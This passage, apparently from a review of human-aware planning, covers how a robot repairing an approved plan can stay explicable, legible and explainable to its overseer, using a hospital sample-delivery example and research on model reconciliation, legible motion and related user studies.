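In some workplaces, a modeller can write the mental model from the rules. Kulkarni and colleagues point to factories and households, where people usually have clear expectations of how to do a task. They also fitted a regression that predicts people's ratings from plan distances. In search and rescue, the robot can start from the map it shares with the commander and record what it alone has discovered since.

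When the modeller knows only part of the mental model, Sreedharan and colleagues mark the uncertain parts as possible and give each a probability. In one search-and-rescue example, the robot is unsure whether the commander holds each of four beliefs, one of which is that a certain path is open. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible mental models. If the robot asks about one of the beliefs, the answer leaves eight.

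A much simpler model keeps only a list of which actions the person expects after each action. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a household robot that explains itself whenever its next action isn't on the list, and then adds that action. If the list starts empty, the robot explains every action the first time. An approved plan would be a natural starting list. The hospital robot's overseer expects a hand-over after the drive to the pharmacy, so driving to the ward instead would trigger an explanation.

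A language model could also stand in for the observer. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) ask a model to judge how a person would see a robot's behaviour. Their subtitle, "An Illusion?", suggests they doubt whether such models have this ability.

The second reference point is the fix the overseer would have chosen for the robot, given the abilities they think it has. Watching how overseers solve problems themselves is of limited help in finding it. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a person's past behaviour reveals what they think they can do, which may differ from what they think the robot can do. If the hospital robot's overseer were carrying the samples, they might phone the pharmacist, but they would expect the robot to do the same only if they believed it could make calls. Some people do confuse the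 robot's abilities with their own. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a passenger who finds a self-driving car's sharp but safe lane change reckless, because they imagine the car has their own driving skills.

A wrong estimate of what the overseer expects can produce a repair that is both slower and more surprising. Suppose the hospital's planner assumes that the overseer would accept only a pharmacist, so the robot makes the nine-step trip to the fridge. If the overseer actually thinks a nurse may sign for samples, they expect the nurse repair. The robot's trip takes four more steps than that repair, and its distance from the expected repair is 0.60 instead of 0.

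The executor cannot directly detect this. Chakraborti and colleagues call the human's real model an "unknown unknown" for the robot. They propose that the robot explain its plan and, if the person remains unsatisfied, conclude that its estimate was wrong and gather more information. This depends on the overseer objecting, and during a repair the objection may arrive after the executor has finished.

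### Making the cheap plan the expected one

Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings than the plan. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, imagine a robot waiter that can't fit between two tables and has to go around them. Diners expect it to take the direct route. Two barriers between the tables would lead them to expect the longer one.

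Barriers only have to be installed once, but odd behaviour can bother people every time it occurs. The researchers' planner weighs the cost of changes such as barriers, how unexpected the robot's plans are, and the cost of those plans. It chose no barriers when the robot served each customer once, and two when the robot might serve the same customers up to ten times.

The researchers also assumed that surprise fades as people see the same behaviour again. With their setting of 0.9, each repetition counts for 90% of the one before, so ten repetitions count as about 6.5 first-time surprises and fifty as about 9.9. They counted the robot's actions in full every time. In a delivery domain where the changes required extra actions from the robot, the planner made no changes over fifty repetitions, because those actions would have outweighed the surprise prevented.

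They tested the method on 20 design problems in each of three standard planning domains. With ten repetitions, the average results were:

| Domain | Change in unexpectedness | Change in plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | −85% | +10% |
| Moving on a grid | −59% | 0% |
| Delivering packages | −39% | +15% |

On the grid, the change only removed diagonal moves that people wrongly thought the robot could make, so its plans stayed the same length. The researchers say that in all three domains, making the change in practice might mean notifying people of a new rule, which is closer to correcting the overseer's mental model than to making a physical change such as moving furniture. The evaluation was entirely computational and used mental models the researchers wrote, so the percentages are based on the formula and not on surprise measured in people.

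This approach suits repairs for disruptions that keep happening. If the pharmacist leaves for lunch every day, the hospital could post a notice that the duty nurse accepts samples between noon and one. The easiest repair would then also be the expected one. The overseer could get the same result by approving a fallback along with the plan, but they would have to foresee the disruption.

### When the expected repair is impossible or too expensive

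One objection is that overseers can expect things the executor can't or shouldn't do. The waiter can't squeeze between the tables, and the expected route through a damaged building may be full of rubble. Even when the expected repair is possible, it may be unsafe or take hours longer than the alternative. An executor that had to meet these expectations would act on every mistake in the overseer's mental model.

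Kulkarni and colleagues reply that the mental model serves as "a guide, and not an oracle". Their method, reconciliation search, builds plans only from actions the robot can perform. It uses closeness to the expected plans to decide which partial plans to extend first, and discards anything above a fixed cost limit. An expected plan that the robot can't carry out may therefore influence the search, but the search can't return it as the robot's plan.

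After the search finds its first valid plan, it has to continue looking for better ones within the cost limit, because adding an action can make a plan more or less explicable. In the paper's example, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense to other drivers, but the last one doesn't. A partial plan that looks more explicable than another may therefore be less explicable once both are complete.

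This reply answers the worry about impossible plans, but it helps less when the overseer's expectations are far from anything the executor can do. The nearest feasible repair may still surprise the overseer, and the executor may have used extra resources to get only slightly closer. The executor could instead explain a repair that uses fewer resources, or combine some explanation with a more expected plan. Besides a limit on the resources used to meet expectations, a repair needs a limit on its distance from the expected ones. If the best repair within the resource limit exceeds the distance limit, the executor should ask the overseer to approve it before going ahead.

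## Third view: make the purpose of the new steps visible

Sometimes the best available repair isn't one the overseer would expect. When the hospital robot drives away from the pharmacy with the samples still on board, the overseer may wonder whether it has given up on the delivery. The third approach aims for legibility, which means the executor chooses steps that reveal its goal early. Most research on legibility concerns moving robots, and the people in the experiments had not approved a plan beforehand.

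### Legible and predictable movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal expects, so predictability is closely related to explicability. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

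Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand bottle of two standing close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right, the reach is longer and less expected, but an observer can soon rule out the left-hand bottle.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, which combines the 2013 paper with a companion, give the mathematics. They assume that the observer expects the robot not to waste effort. If the robot has moved from S to Q, the observer gives each candidate goal G the probability

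P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

C is the cost of the path so far, V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point, P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour if G is the real goal. If the two bottles were equally likely at first, and the path so far includes no detour for the right-hand bottle but a detour of 2 units for the left-hand one, the odds are e² to 1 in favour of the right, which is a probability of about 88%.

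The legibility of a whole movement lasting T seconds is a weighted average of the probability the observer gives the true goal G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) can be T − *t*, so that an early correct guess counts for more than a late one. Predictability is exp(−C), where C is the cost of the whole path, so a detour that makes a movement legible also makes it less predictable.

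### What people saw in the movements

Dragan and colleagues tested this with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and their correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came, while wrong guesses scored 0.

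The legible movements averaged 6.75 on this score and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The predictable movements matched expectations better, by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but each explained only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

HERB was an exception, because people found its direct reach no more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each imagined a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. An executor can therefore mislead its observer if it calculates legibility from a wrong idea of what that observer considers efficient.

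A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate. Each participant watched one of seven versions of the dot's movement, from a direct path to a very wide curve. Legibility rose with exaggeration, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the widest curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the movement can be, since their formula assumes that the observer considers only the listed goals.

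### From movements to plans

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply the idea to sequences of actions. The method is older than the date suggests, since Persiani, in *Thesis Contents*, lists the paper under a 2021 workshop. It works with ordinary planners and has four steps:

1. Generate many different plans that reach the true goal in the executor's own model. The planner finds a plan, forbids it and searches again.
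2. Translate the problem, the plans and the candidate goals into the model that the observer is thought to have of the executor.
3. For each plan, work out what probabilities the observer would give the candidate goals after every step. Score how close these are to certainty about the true goal, and average the scores.
4. Subtract a penalty γ for each unit of plan cost, and choose the plan with the highest result.

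Step 3 needs a model of how the observer reasons. Persiani and Hellström use a ratio:

R = (cost of the cheapest plan for a goal) / (cost of the cheapest plan for that goal that includes the steps seen so far)

R is 1 if the steps seen so far fit an efficient plan for the goal, and falls as the detour grows. The probability of seeing those steps given the goal is proportional to exp(R/τ). The lower the "temperature" τ, the more strongly the observer reacts to detours. Multiplying this probability by each goal's prior probability, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives the observer's new beliefs.

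In their rescue example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot announces its destination at the start, and its route is meant to keep confirming the announcement. The robot plans on the assumption that the commander thinks it could be heading for any room and doesn't know about the obstacles inside. The legible route crosses some of these obstacles and is less efficient, because the most efficient route would take the robot towards other rooms first.

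Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems in each of nine standard domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows results for five of the domains for an observer who sees every action, with 200 plans to choose from. All figures are relative to the shortest plan, which has a value of 1.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Plan length, γ = 0.01 |
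|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In logistics, the package-delivery domain, plans made with a small penalty kept a useful part of the gain in legibility and took 17% more steps. On the grid, plans got longer but hardly more legible. Without a penalty, the planner could raise its score in blocks-world and logistics by looping, which would probably confuse a person. At γ = 0.1, the method mostly returned the shortest plan.

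Persiani and Hellström write that they could always get more legible plans by accepting longer ones, but their intrusion-detection domain showed no gain when the observer saw every action. When they hid 80% of the actions and details from the observer, the unpenalized gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15, though the gain in a kitchen domain hardly changed. An overseer who reads only a summary log may therefore miss the signal. The study had no human participants, and Persiani and Hellström leave to future work whether human judgements of legibility follow their model.

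### The robot leaves the pharmacy

The same formula shows why repair C, the trip to the ward fridge, is hard to recognize. Suppose the overseer follows every step on a screen, hasn't heard that the pharmacist is out, and considers three goals equally likely:

- finish the delivery and log it;
- return the samples to the ward for good;
- give the samples to a technician in the laboratory.

From the pharmacy, the shortest delivery takes three steps: hand over the samples, drive to the records office and log. If the robot drives to the ward first, it takes five, so R = 3/5 = 0.6. Returning the samples takes two steps either way, so R = 1. The laboratory takes two steps directly and three by way of the ward, so R = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. With τ set to 0.1 for illustration, the weights are e⁶ ≈ 403, e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 and e^6.67 ≈ 786, so the delivery has a probability of about 2%.

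| Latest step seen in repair C | Finish the delivery | Return to the ward | Take to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Drive to the ward | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| Store the samples | <1% | 99% | <1% |
| Retrieve the samples | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Drive back to the pharmacy | 56% | 22% | 22% |

As long as the samples are in the fridge, the overseer has good reason to think the robot has abandoned the delivery. If the pharmacist is out for an hour, the samples could be there for most of it.

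Now suppose the samples come with a delivery form that has to end up in the same place as the samples. Before leaving, the robot puts the form on the pharmacy counter. This adds one step to a delivery, but the robot would have to come back for the form if it took the samples anywhere else permanently.

| Latest step seen in the variant | Finish the delivery | Return to the ward | Take to the laboratory |
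|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the form at the pharmacy | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Drive to the ward | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| Store the samples | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| Retrieve the samples | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| Drive back to the pharmacy | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The trip to the ward still raises some doubt, but the delivery remains the most likely goal throughout. The exact percentages depend on τ and on the list of goals. The model cannot represent an overseer who also suspects a malfunction, and an unexplained form on a counter might strengthen that suspicion.

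### More steps to check

Leaving the form adds nothing to the delivery beyond what the hand-over does. It only informs the overseer, so a planner that minimizes plan distance would never add this step. The variant keeps all the approved actions and adds five, which gives it an action distance of 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, compared with 0.44 for repair C. Reordering a repair's steps to make it more legible would not change its action distance, but would usually increase its state-sequence distance.

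This view conflicts with the first over the overseer's work as well as the formula. A legible repair may make the purpose of each step easier to see, but the overseer also has to check the steps added to signal that purpose. For instance, the form might carry a patient's name, so the robot shouldn't leave it on an unattended counter. Nobody has measured whether seeing the purpose sooner saves an overseer more time than checking the extra steps takes.

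The designer can limit the conflict by allowing signalling steps only where the doubt would be serious and long-lasting. These steps add little to the nurse repair, because the hand-over follows at once. They are much more useful in the fridge repair, because the samples may sit in the ward for an hour.

### Acting out the purpose or stating it

The robot could also send a message, such as "Keeping samples cold in the ward fridge until the pharmacist returns." In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people each watched ten short videos of a four-legged robot and predicted its next action. About 14% of predictions were right without a signal, compared with 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or gestured, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text.

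The text and speech nearly named the answer that participants had to choose, so the high scores with them are unsurprising. Cohen and colleagues also used body movements that nobody had optimized for legibility, and they warn that online videos may exaggerate the advantage of explicit signals. Even so, the gap between explicit signals and body movement is large. With body movement, people were slightly less confident in their predictions than with no signal, although they were right three times as often.

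An executor that can message the overseer should probably do so, and use legible steps where messages can't get through or the overseer is likely to miss them. Legible steps also need the overseer's attention. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that people's distraction changed the effects of legible motion in hallway encounters with a robot.

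### When the overseer already knows the goal

An overseer who approved a delivery wouldn't normally consider the three goals equally likely at the start. Suppose they are 98% sure that the robot's goal is still to deliver the samples. Under repair C, the formula lowers their confidence to 63% after the drive to the ward and 24% once the samples are in the fridge, so even a confident overseer could come to doubt the repair. If they are completely certain, no step can change their mind, and legibility adds nothing.

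It also helps if the overseer knows about the disruption, because they then expect repair C. If they again start with three equally likely goals, they give delivery a 49% probability after the robot drives to the ward, the same as returning the samples for good. Once the robot takes the samples out of the fridge, the probability of delivery rises to 99% without any signalling step.

An overseer who is sure of the goal may still want to know what the executor will do next. Sreedharan and colleagues define the predictability of a partly executed plan as inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks it could still be completed. The measure for motion depends on cost instead. Once the robot is in the ward, the overseer may wonder whether it will bring the samples back itself or ask a porter to. A step that rules out the porter makes the rest of the repair more predictable without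 revealing anything new about the goal.

The overseer may also know their own goal without knowing how the executor has interpreted it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems where a person and a robot control a movement together. The robot has no goal of its own, so its motion shows what it believes the person wants, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. The hospital robot also has to infer what its overseer wants, because the overseer never specified whether the pharmacist had to receive the samples in person. Driving to the ward fridge when a nurse is on duty at the pharmacy suggests that the robot assumed this was required, but only to an overseer who knows the nurse was there.

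## Fourth view: correct the overseer's picture of the situation

An overseer who doesn't know that the pharmacist is out will struggle to understand why the robot is going to the ward, however clearly it signals its goal. Under the fourth approach, the executor keeps the repair it has chosen and tells the overseer the facts that make it sensible. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this model reconciliation. Earlier planners mostly justified their plans in terms of their own models. The paper calls this a "soliloquy", which may help an expert debugging the planner but not someone who pictures the task differently.

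### Two models of one task

The method compares the executor's model of the task, M_R, with the overseer's mental model, M_H. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that works in M. The executor's plan has the lowest cost in M_R, but an overseer reasoning from M_H may think that it fails or that a lower-cost plan exists.

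An explanation E is a set of changes to the overseer's model. Each change adds or removes one item, which can be a fact about the initial state, a goal, or a precondition, effect or cost of an action. Every change must bring the overseer's model into line with the executor's, which rules out convenient falsehoods. The explanation is complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Once the overseer accepts the changes, no other plan looks better to them. Showing only that the plan works is not enough, even if it is better than the one the overseer expected, because the correction that makes it look possible can combine with another mistaken belief to make a third plan look better still.

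### The robot that must tuck its hand

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, whose task is to carry a block from one place to another. Before driving, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over.

In the robot's model, moving requires the hand to be tucked and the robot to be crouching. Tucking achieves both, because the torso has to come down for the arm to rest on the base. The robot's optimal plan therefore has four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. In the person's model, moving requires neither condition, and tucking does not lower the torso. The person therefore expects three actions and sees the tuck as unnecessary.

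The two models differ in three facts, but the robot needs to mention only that moving requires a tucked hand. The shortest plan the person can then think of is the robot's four-action plan.

Suppose the person later learns that moving also requires a crouch. They still don't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they now expect a five-action plan with a separate crouch, and the robot's plan seems to fail. The first explanation is still true, but it is no longer sufficient now that the person has learned another true fact.

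The robot can prevent this by telling the person two facts at the start: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a crouch. Its plan then remains among those with the fewest actions, whatever else the person learns about the three differences. The person may still wonder why the robot tucked its hand, since crouching without tucking would also take one action. The robot could instead say that moving requires a tucked hand and that tucking lowers the torso. This explanation is just as short, holds up equally well as the person learns more, and also accounts for the tucked hand.

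### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | Facts the executor gives | Is the plan optimal afterwards? | Does it stay optimal as more differences emerge? | Facts for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Plan patch | Differences in the actions the plan uses | Not always | Not always | 3 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest that make the plan optimal | Yes | Not always | 1 |
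| Minimally monotonic | The fewest that keep it optimal whatever else emerges | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The executor can build both patches without a search because it only has to compare the models. A plan patch can include facts that don't matter. It can also leave the overseer's mistaken beliefs about actions outside the plan uncorrected, and those beliefs may make an alternative look better than the plan.

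To find a minimally complete explanation, the executor starts from the overseer's model and changes one item at a time to match its own. After each change, it solves the planning problem again and checks whether its plan is now optimal. It tries sets of one change before sets of two, so the first success is the shortest explanation. It also tries changes to actions in its own plan or the overseer's expected plan first, since other changes can't yet affect the comparison.

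The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the executor's own model. The executor looks for the largest set of facts it can leave out while its plan stays optimal no matter which of them the overseer learns later, and the explanation consists of the remaining facts.

Both searches can be slow, because ten differences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models and each one is a planning problem. On one block-stacking problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, almost two hours, with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with three simpler checks:

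- the plan works in the changed model;
- it has become cheaper there, or the overseer's expected plan now fails;
- every action in it supports something later.

These checks can pass too early. In two of four package-delivery problems, the fast version stopped at three facts, but a complete explanation required five.

How much the overseer is spared also varies. When the models had ten differences, minimally complete explanations had one to three facts in the block-stacking and rover domains. In the delivery domain, where the models differed in five facts, the explanations had four or five.

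### The disruption as the missing fact

Researchers developed model reconciliation for new plans, but it fits repairs well, because a disruption is a difference between the two models that arises after approval. The overseer described under the second view knows that the hospital lets only a pharmacist accept samples and that the samples must stay cold. Once they hear that the pharmacist is out for an hour, they expect repair C, the trip to the ward fridge, so that one fact is the smallest complete explanation of the repair.

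That explanation works only because the overseer's other beliefs are correct. But an overseer can approve a plan while holding mistaken beliefs that the plan doesn't rely on. The table shows what happens with two such mistakes, counting the wait at the pharmacy as one step.

| Overseer's other mistakes | Repair expected after hearing only that the pharmacist is out | Facts needed to explain repair C |
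|---|---|---|
| None | Ward fridge, 9 steps | 1 |
| Thinks a nurse may sign for samples | Duty nurse, 5 steps | 2 |
| Doesn't know the samples must stay cold | Wait at the pharmacy, 6 steps | 2 |
| Both | Duty nurse, 5 steps | 3 |

In the last three rows, naming the disruption is not enough. If an executor sends only "pharmacist out until one o'clock", the message is true, but an overseer who thinks a nurse may sign will still find the trip to the ward odd. A plan patch would also fail here, because repair C has no step involving a nurse and the patch would therefore leave out the rule about nurses.

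The opposite problem can arise with repair A, the hand-over to the duty nurse. Suppose the hospital lets nurses sign for samples, but the overseer thinks it doesn't. Once the overseer learns the rule, the repair counts as optimal in their picture, because it has five steps, as the approved plan does. The smallest complete explanation is therefore "a nurse may sign for samples", which doesn't mention the pharmacist's absence. The overseer would know that the new plan is as good as the old one but not why the robot changed it.

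*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) defines a stricter test for when a person asks about a particular alternative. The executor's plan must be better than that alternative, not just as good. If the alternative is the approved plan, the executor has to mention the absence. This test should probably be the default for repairs, since an overseer who has approved a plan always has an alternative in mind.

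The guarantee behind monotonic explanations covers only the differences that existed when the executor computed the explanation. If the ward fridge then breaks down, the executor's own model changes and the executor has to compute the explanation again.

### When the executor's model is the wrong one

Model reconciliation always moves the overseer's model towards the executor's. That is reasonable for facts the executor has observed, such as an empty pharmacy, but it can also change the overseer's understanding of the goal. Suppose the overseer meant the pharmacist to take custody of the samples personally, while the executor's goal is only "samples delivered". The executor could explain the nurse repair by telling the overseer that the goal does not include the pharmacist's custody.

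This accurately describes the executor's goal. But the overseer set the task, so the mismatch shows that the executor misunderstood it. The explanation is still useful if the overseer can respond, because it reveals the mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person accept the update or negotiate, for example to change the robot's model instead. Sreedharan and colleagues likewise note that the robot's model need not be correct. An executor that explains a repair by a difference in goals should therefore wait for an answer before going ahead.

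### When the executor is unsure what the overseer knows

The robot may not know whether someone has already told the overseer about the pharmacist. Sreedharan and colleagues offer two solutions, conformant and conditional explanations. A conformant explanation works for every mental model the overseer might have. The executor builds two extreme models instead of testing them all. The most permissive model includes every uncertain belief that makes planning easier, and the strictest includes every one that makes it harder. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the strict one, it is optimal in all the models in between. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for separate searches.

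A conformant explanation may tell the overseer things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues suspect could annoy people and reduce their trust. A conditional explanation therefore includes questions. The hospital robot could ask, "Do you know the pharmacist is out?" and give the fact only if the answer is no. For a single fact, the question takes as much of the overseer's attention as the fact would, so asking helps only when the answer could make several further facts unnecessary. In many of the researchers' test problems, the conditional explanation had at least as many questions and facts combined as the conformant explanation had facts.

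The same method can produce one explanation for several overseers with different beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues also cite an extension for people who know only a simplified version of the executor's model.

### People explaining plans

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these ideas on people in a simulation of the search-and-rescue task described earlier, in which the commander's map is out of date. Of the human studies on explanation covered so far, this is the closest to plan repair, because the map is missing which paths have been blocked or opened, but no participant had approved an earlier plan.

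In the first study, students played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map, the plan and their teammate's faulty map, and annotated the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve students had no further instructions, and ten were also asked to use as little information as possible. The researchers excluded five others who misunderstood the task.

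People who weren't asked to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps, which amounts to a model patch. Those who were asked mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details unprompted, and they list that hypothesis as failed. The maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit, so people had little reason to be selective.

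Most participants agreed that map updates were necessary to explain their plans, but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added written comments. Some compared the plan with particular alternatives or gave the costs of both. Others left out facts that the teammate would discover by watching. For example, if the robot gets through a corridor, the rubble there must be gone. An overseer who reviews a repair afterwards may therefore need a shorter explanation than one who must approve it beforehand.

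The study shows that people can explain plans by correcting someone's model, and that they can be brief when asked. Because the researchers asked them to annotate a map, we can't tell from it whether people would naturally explain plans this way.

### People judging plans

In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander on the same 12 maps. The screen showed a starting point, a goal and a map that might be out of date. When the player asked for a plan, the robot's route appeared on the map, and the player had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable, or pass. Before deciding, they could request an explanation, which listed changes to their map.

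Players gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 for getting an explanation and none for passing. The researchers also warned them of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't work, although the set contained no such plan. Players received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 depending on their score.

On six maps, the robot always showed its own optimal plan, and a player who asked for an explanation got a randomly chosen type: a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. On the other six, some players saw either a plan that was optimal on their own map or a compromise between that plan and the robot's.

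Players who requested an explanation were, in the researchers' words, "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". This was true even on maps where a plan patch proved only that the plan would work, and the correct choice was not to call the plan optimal. Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

As the researchers had predicted, players requested explanations much less often for plans that were optimal on their own map, but they still did so about a third of the time. This was partly because of the scoring. A correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so requesting an explanation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 7 percentage points. The threat of losing 400 points gave players another reason to be cautious. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people are not perfect planners and may not recognize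 the best route on their own map. An overseer might ask for a reason even when a repair exactly matches their expectations.

Conversely, players sometimes didn't ask for an explanation when the plan looked suboptimal on their map. Two papers on the same study give different rates for this, about 40% in Sreedharan and colleagues' account and 20–25% in a paper on the MEGA planner. Players seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily.

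The counts in these papers are inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. Twenty-seven people with 12 maps each would give 324 responses, but the 2018 paper reports 382 cases that required explanations, plus 40 plans that matched the player's map and 25 compromises. The MEGA paper gives 382 as the total number of responses and bases its comparison on two maps, with only 13 plans of the matching kind. "About a third" could therefore mean about 13 requests (a third of 40) or about four (a third of 13).

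At the end of the study, a majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. The study had no comparison group that played without explanations, so the increase could have come from seeing one sensible plan after another. Since every plan worked, the study also can't show whether explanations help people place less trust in a robot that deserves less.

### Judging a plan correctly and accepting it

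The players in the second study judged whether a plan was optimal. They never decided whether to let the robot go ahead, and nothing in the game depended on what they wanted from the mission beyond reaching the goal. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations lead people to accept plans.

Whether a repair is optimal doesn't settle whether the overseer will accept it. The hospital overseer may agree that the nurse repair is the shortest plan and still refuse it because they want the pharmacist to take custody. They may also see that the fridge repair is longer than necessary and approve it anyway. An overseer who correctly judges a repair optimal knows that the executor has used its resources well given its own goals. Whether the repair keeps what they meant to approve is a separate judgement, which the study didn't measure.

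The accuracy result has two further limits. The researchers scored only the players who had requested an explanation, because the others might have been working from a different picture of the map. Players who chose to ask may have been more careful than the rest. The set also contained no faulty plan, so the study couldn't test whether players would accept a bad plan because it came with a convincing explanation, which is the most dangerous mistake.

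### Balancing the plan against the explanation

An executor can meet the overseer's expectations, explain why it hasn't, or do some of each. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, built a planner called MEGA that chooses the plan and the explanation together. Among the plans that the robot can carry out and that the explanation makes optimal for the person, it minimizes

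|E| + α · |C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)|

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation and the second term is the extra cost to the robot of not following its own best plan. Here α multiplies the robot's extra cost, so a large α favours the robot's cheapest plan. In the formula for explicable planning, a large α had the opposite effect.

In their search-and-rescue example, the robot has to photograph a location, and the route the commander expects it to take is blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another route, which is slow but requires it to explain only that the expected route is blocked. Its best plan is faster and uses a passage that the collapse has opened. For the commander to see that this plan is best, the robot has to report the blockage and two newly open stretches of path.

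MEGA searches outwards from the person's model. For each changed model, it finds the plan the person would then expect and that plan's cost to the robot. It keeps the best combination of model and plan so far, and stops when the person's best plan is also the robot's. If α changes later, the planner only has to rescore the stored options.

The averages from the user-study maps show how large the trade-off can be:

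| Plan | Facts explained | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 |

With these figures, the planner would choose the expected plan when α is below about 0.13, the compromise when α is between that and 0.5, and the robot's optimal plan above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of problems, so the thresholds are only illustrative. Players requested explanations for the compromise plans about as often as for the robot's optimal ones, because both looked suboptimal until the robot explained them. A compromise therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't make the overseer less likely to need one.

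Suppose the hospital lets nurses sign but the overseer thinks only a pharmacist may, and the robot has to report the disruption whichever repair it chooses. The nurse repair has five steps and requires telling the overseer that the pharmacist is out and that a nurse may sign. The fridge repair requires telling the overseer only the first fact but takes four more steps. The nurse repair scores 2 and the fridge repair scores 1 + 4α, so the robot should go to the nurse if α is above 0.25. A designer who sets α below 0.25 makes the robot drive to the ward and back to avoid telling the overseer that nurses may sign.

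The objective gives every fact equal weight, whether it is a blocked door or a change to a safety rule. It also leaves out the work of checking the plan itself, which Chakraborti and colleagues want future versions to include. Computing time is also a problem for repairs. Even a simplified version of MEGA took between 53 seconds and about 93 minutes on problems with ten model differences. The researchers see an advantage in spending this time during planning, so that the person doesn't have to wait for an explanation after asking. But a repair is planned after something has already gone wrong, so the overseer may have to wait anyway.

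### The order of the facts

The overseer's expectations change with each fact they learn, so the order can matter even when the final picture is the same. The overseer in repair C needs three facts to understand the repair. If they first hear that the pharmacist is out, they expect the robot to go to the nurse. When they learn that nurses can't sign, they expect it to wait. They expect it to go to the fridge only after learning that the samples must stay cold. If they learn the two rules first, they expect the robot to follow the approved plan until they hear that the pharmacist is out, and then they expect it to go to the fridge. The second order avoids two wrong guesses but delays the news about the pharmacist. If the messages arrive minutes apart, an overseer who gets them in the first order may phone the nurse before learning that nurses can't sign.

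In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) mention their earlier work on how order influences the way people interpret an explanation. Equally short explanations can also differ in their effect. In a study reported by Sreedharan and colleagues, people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and seemed to prefer facts about what actions do.

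### Explaining during execution

Zakershahrak and colleagues go further and spread the facts over the course of the plan, so that they take less mental effort to absorb. Their example is a voice assistant for a man whose morning routine has to change. It waits until he is about to make coffee to tell him there are no beans, and until he needs to call a taxi to tell him his car has broken down.

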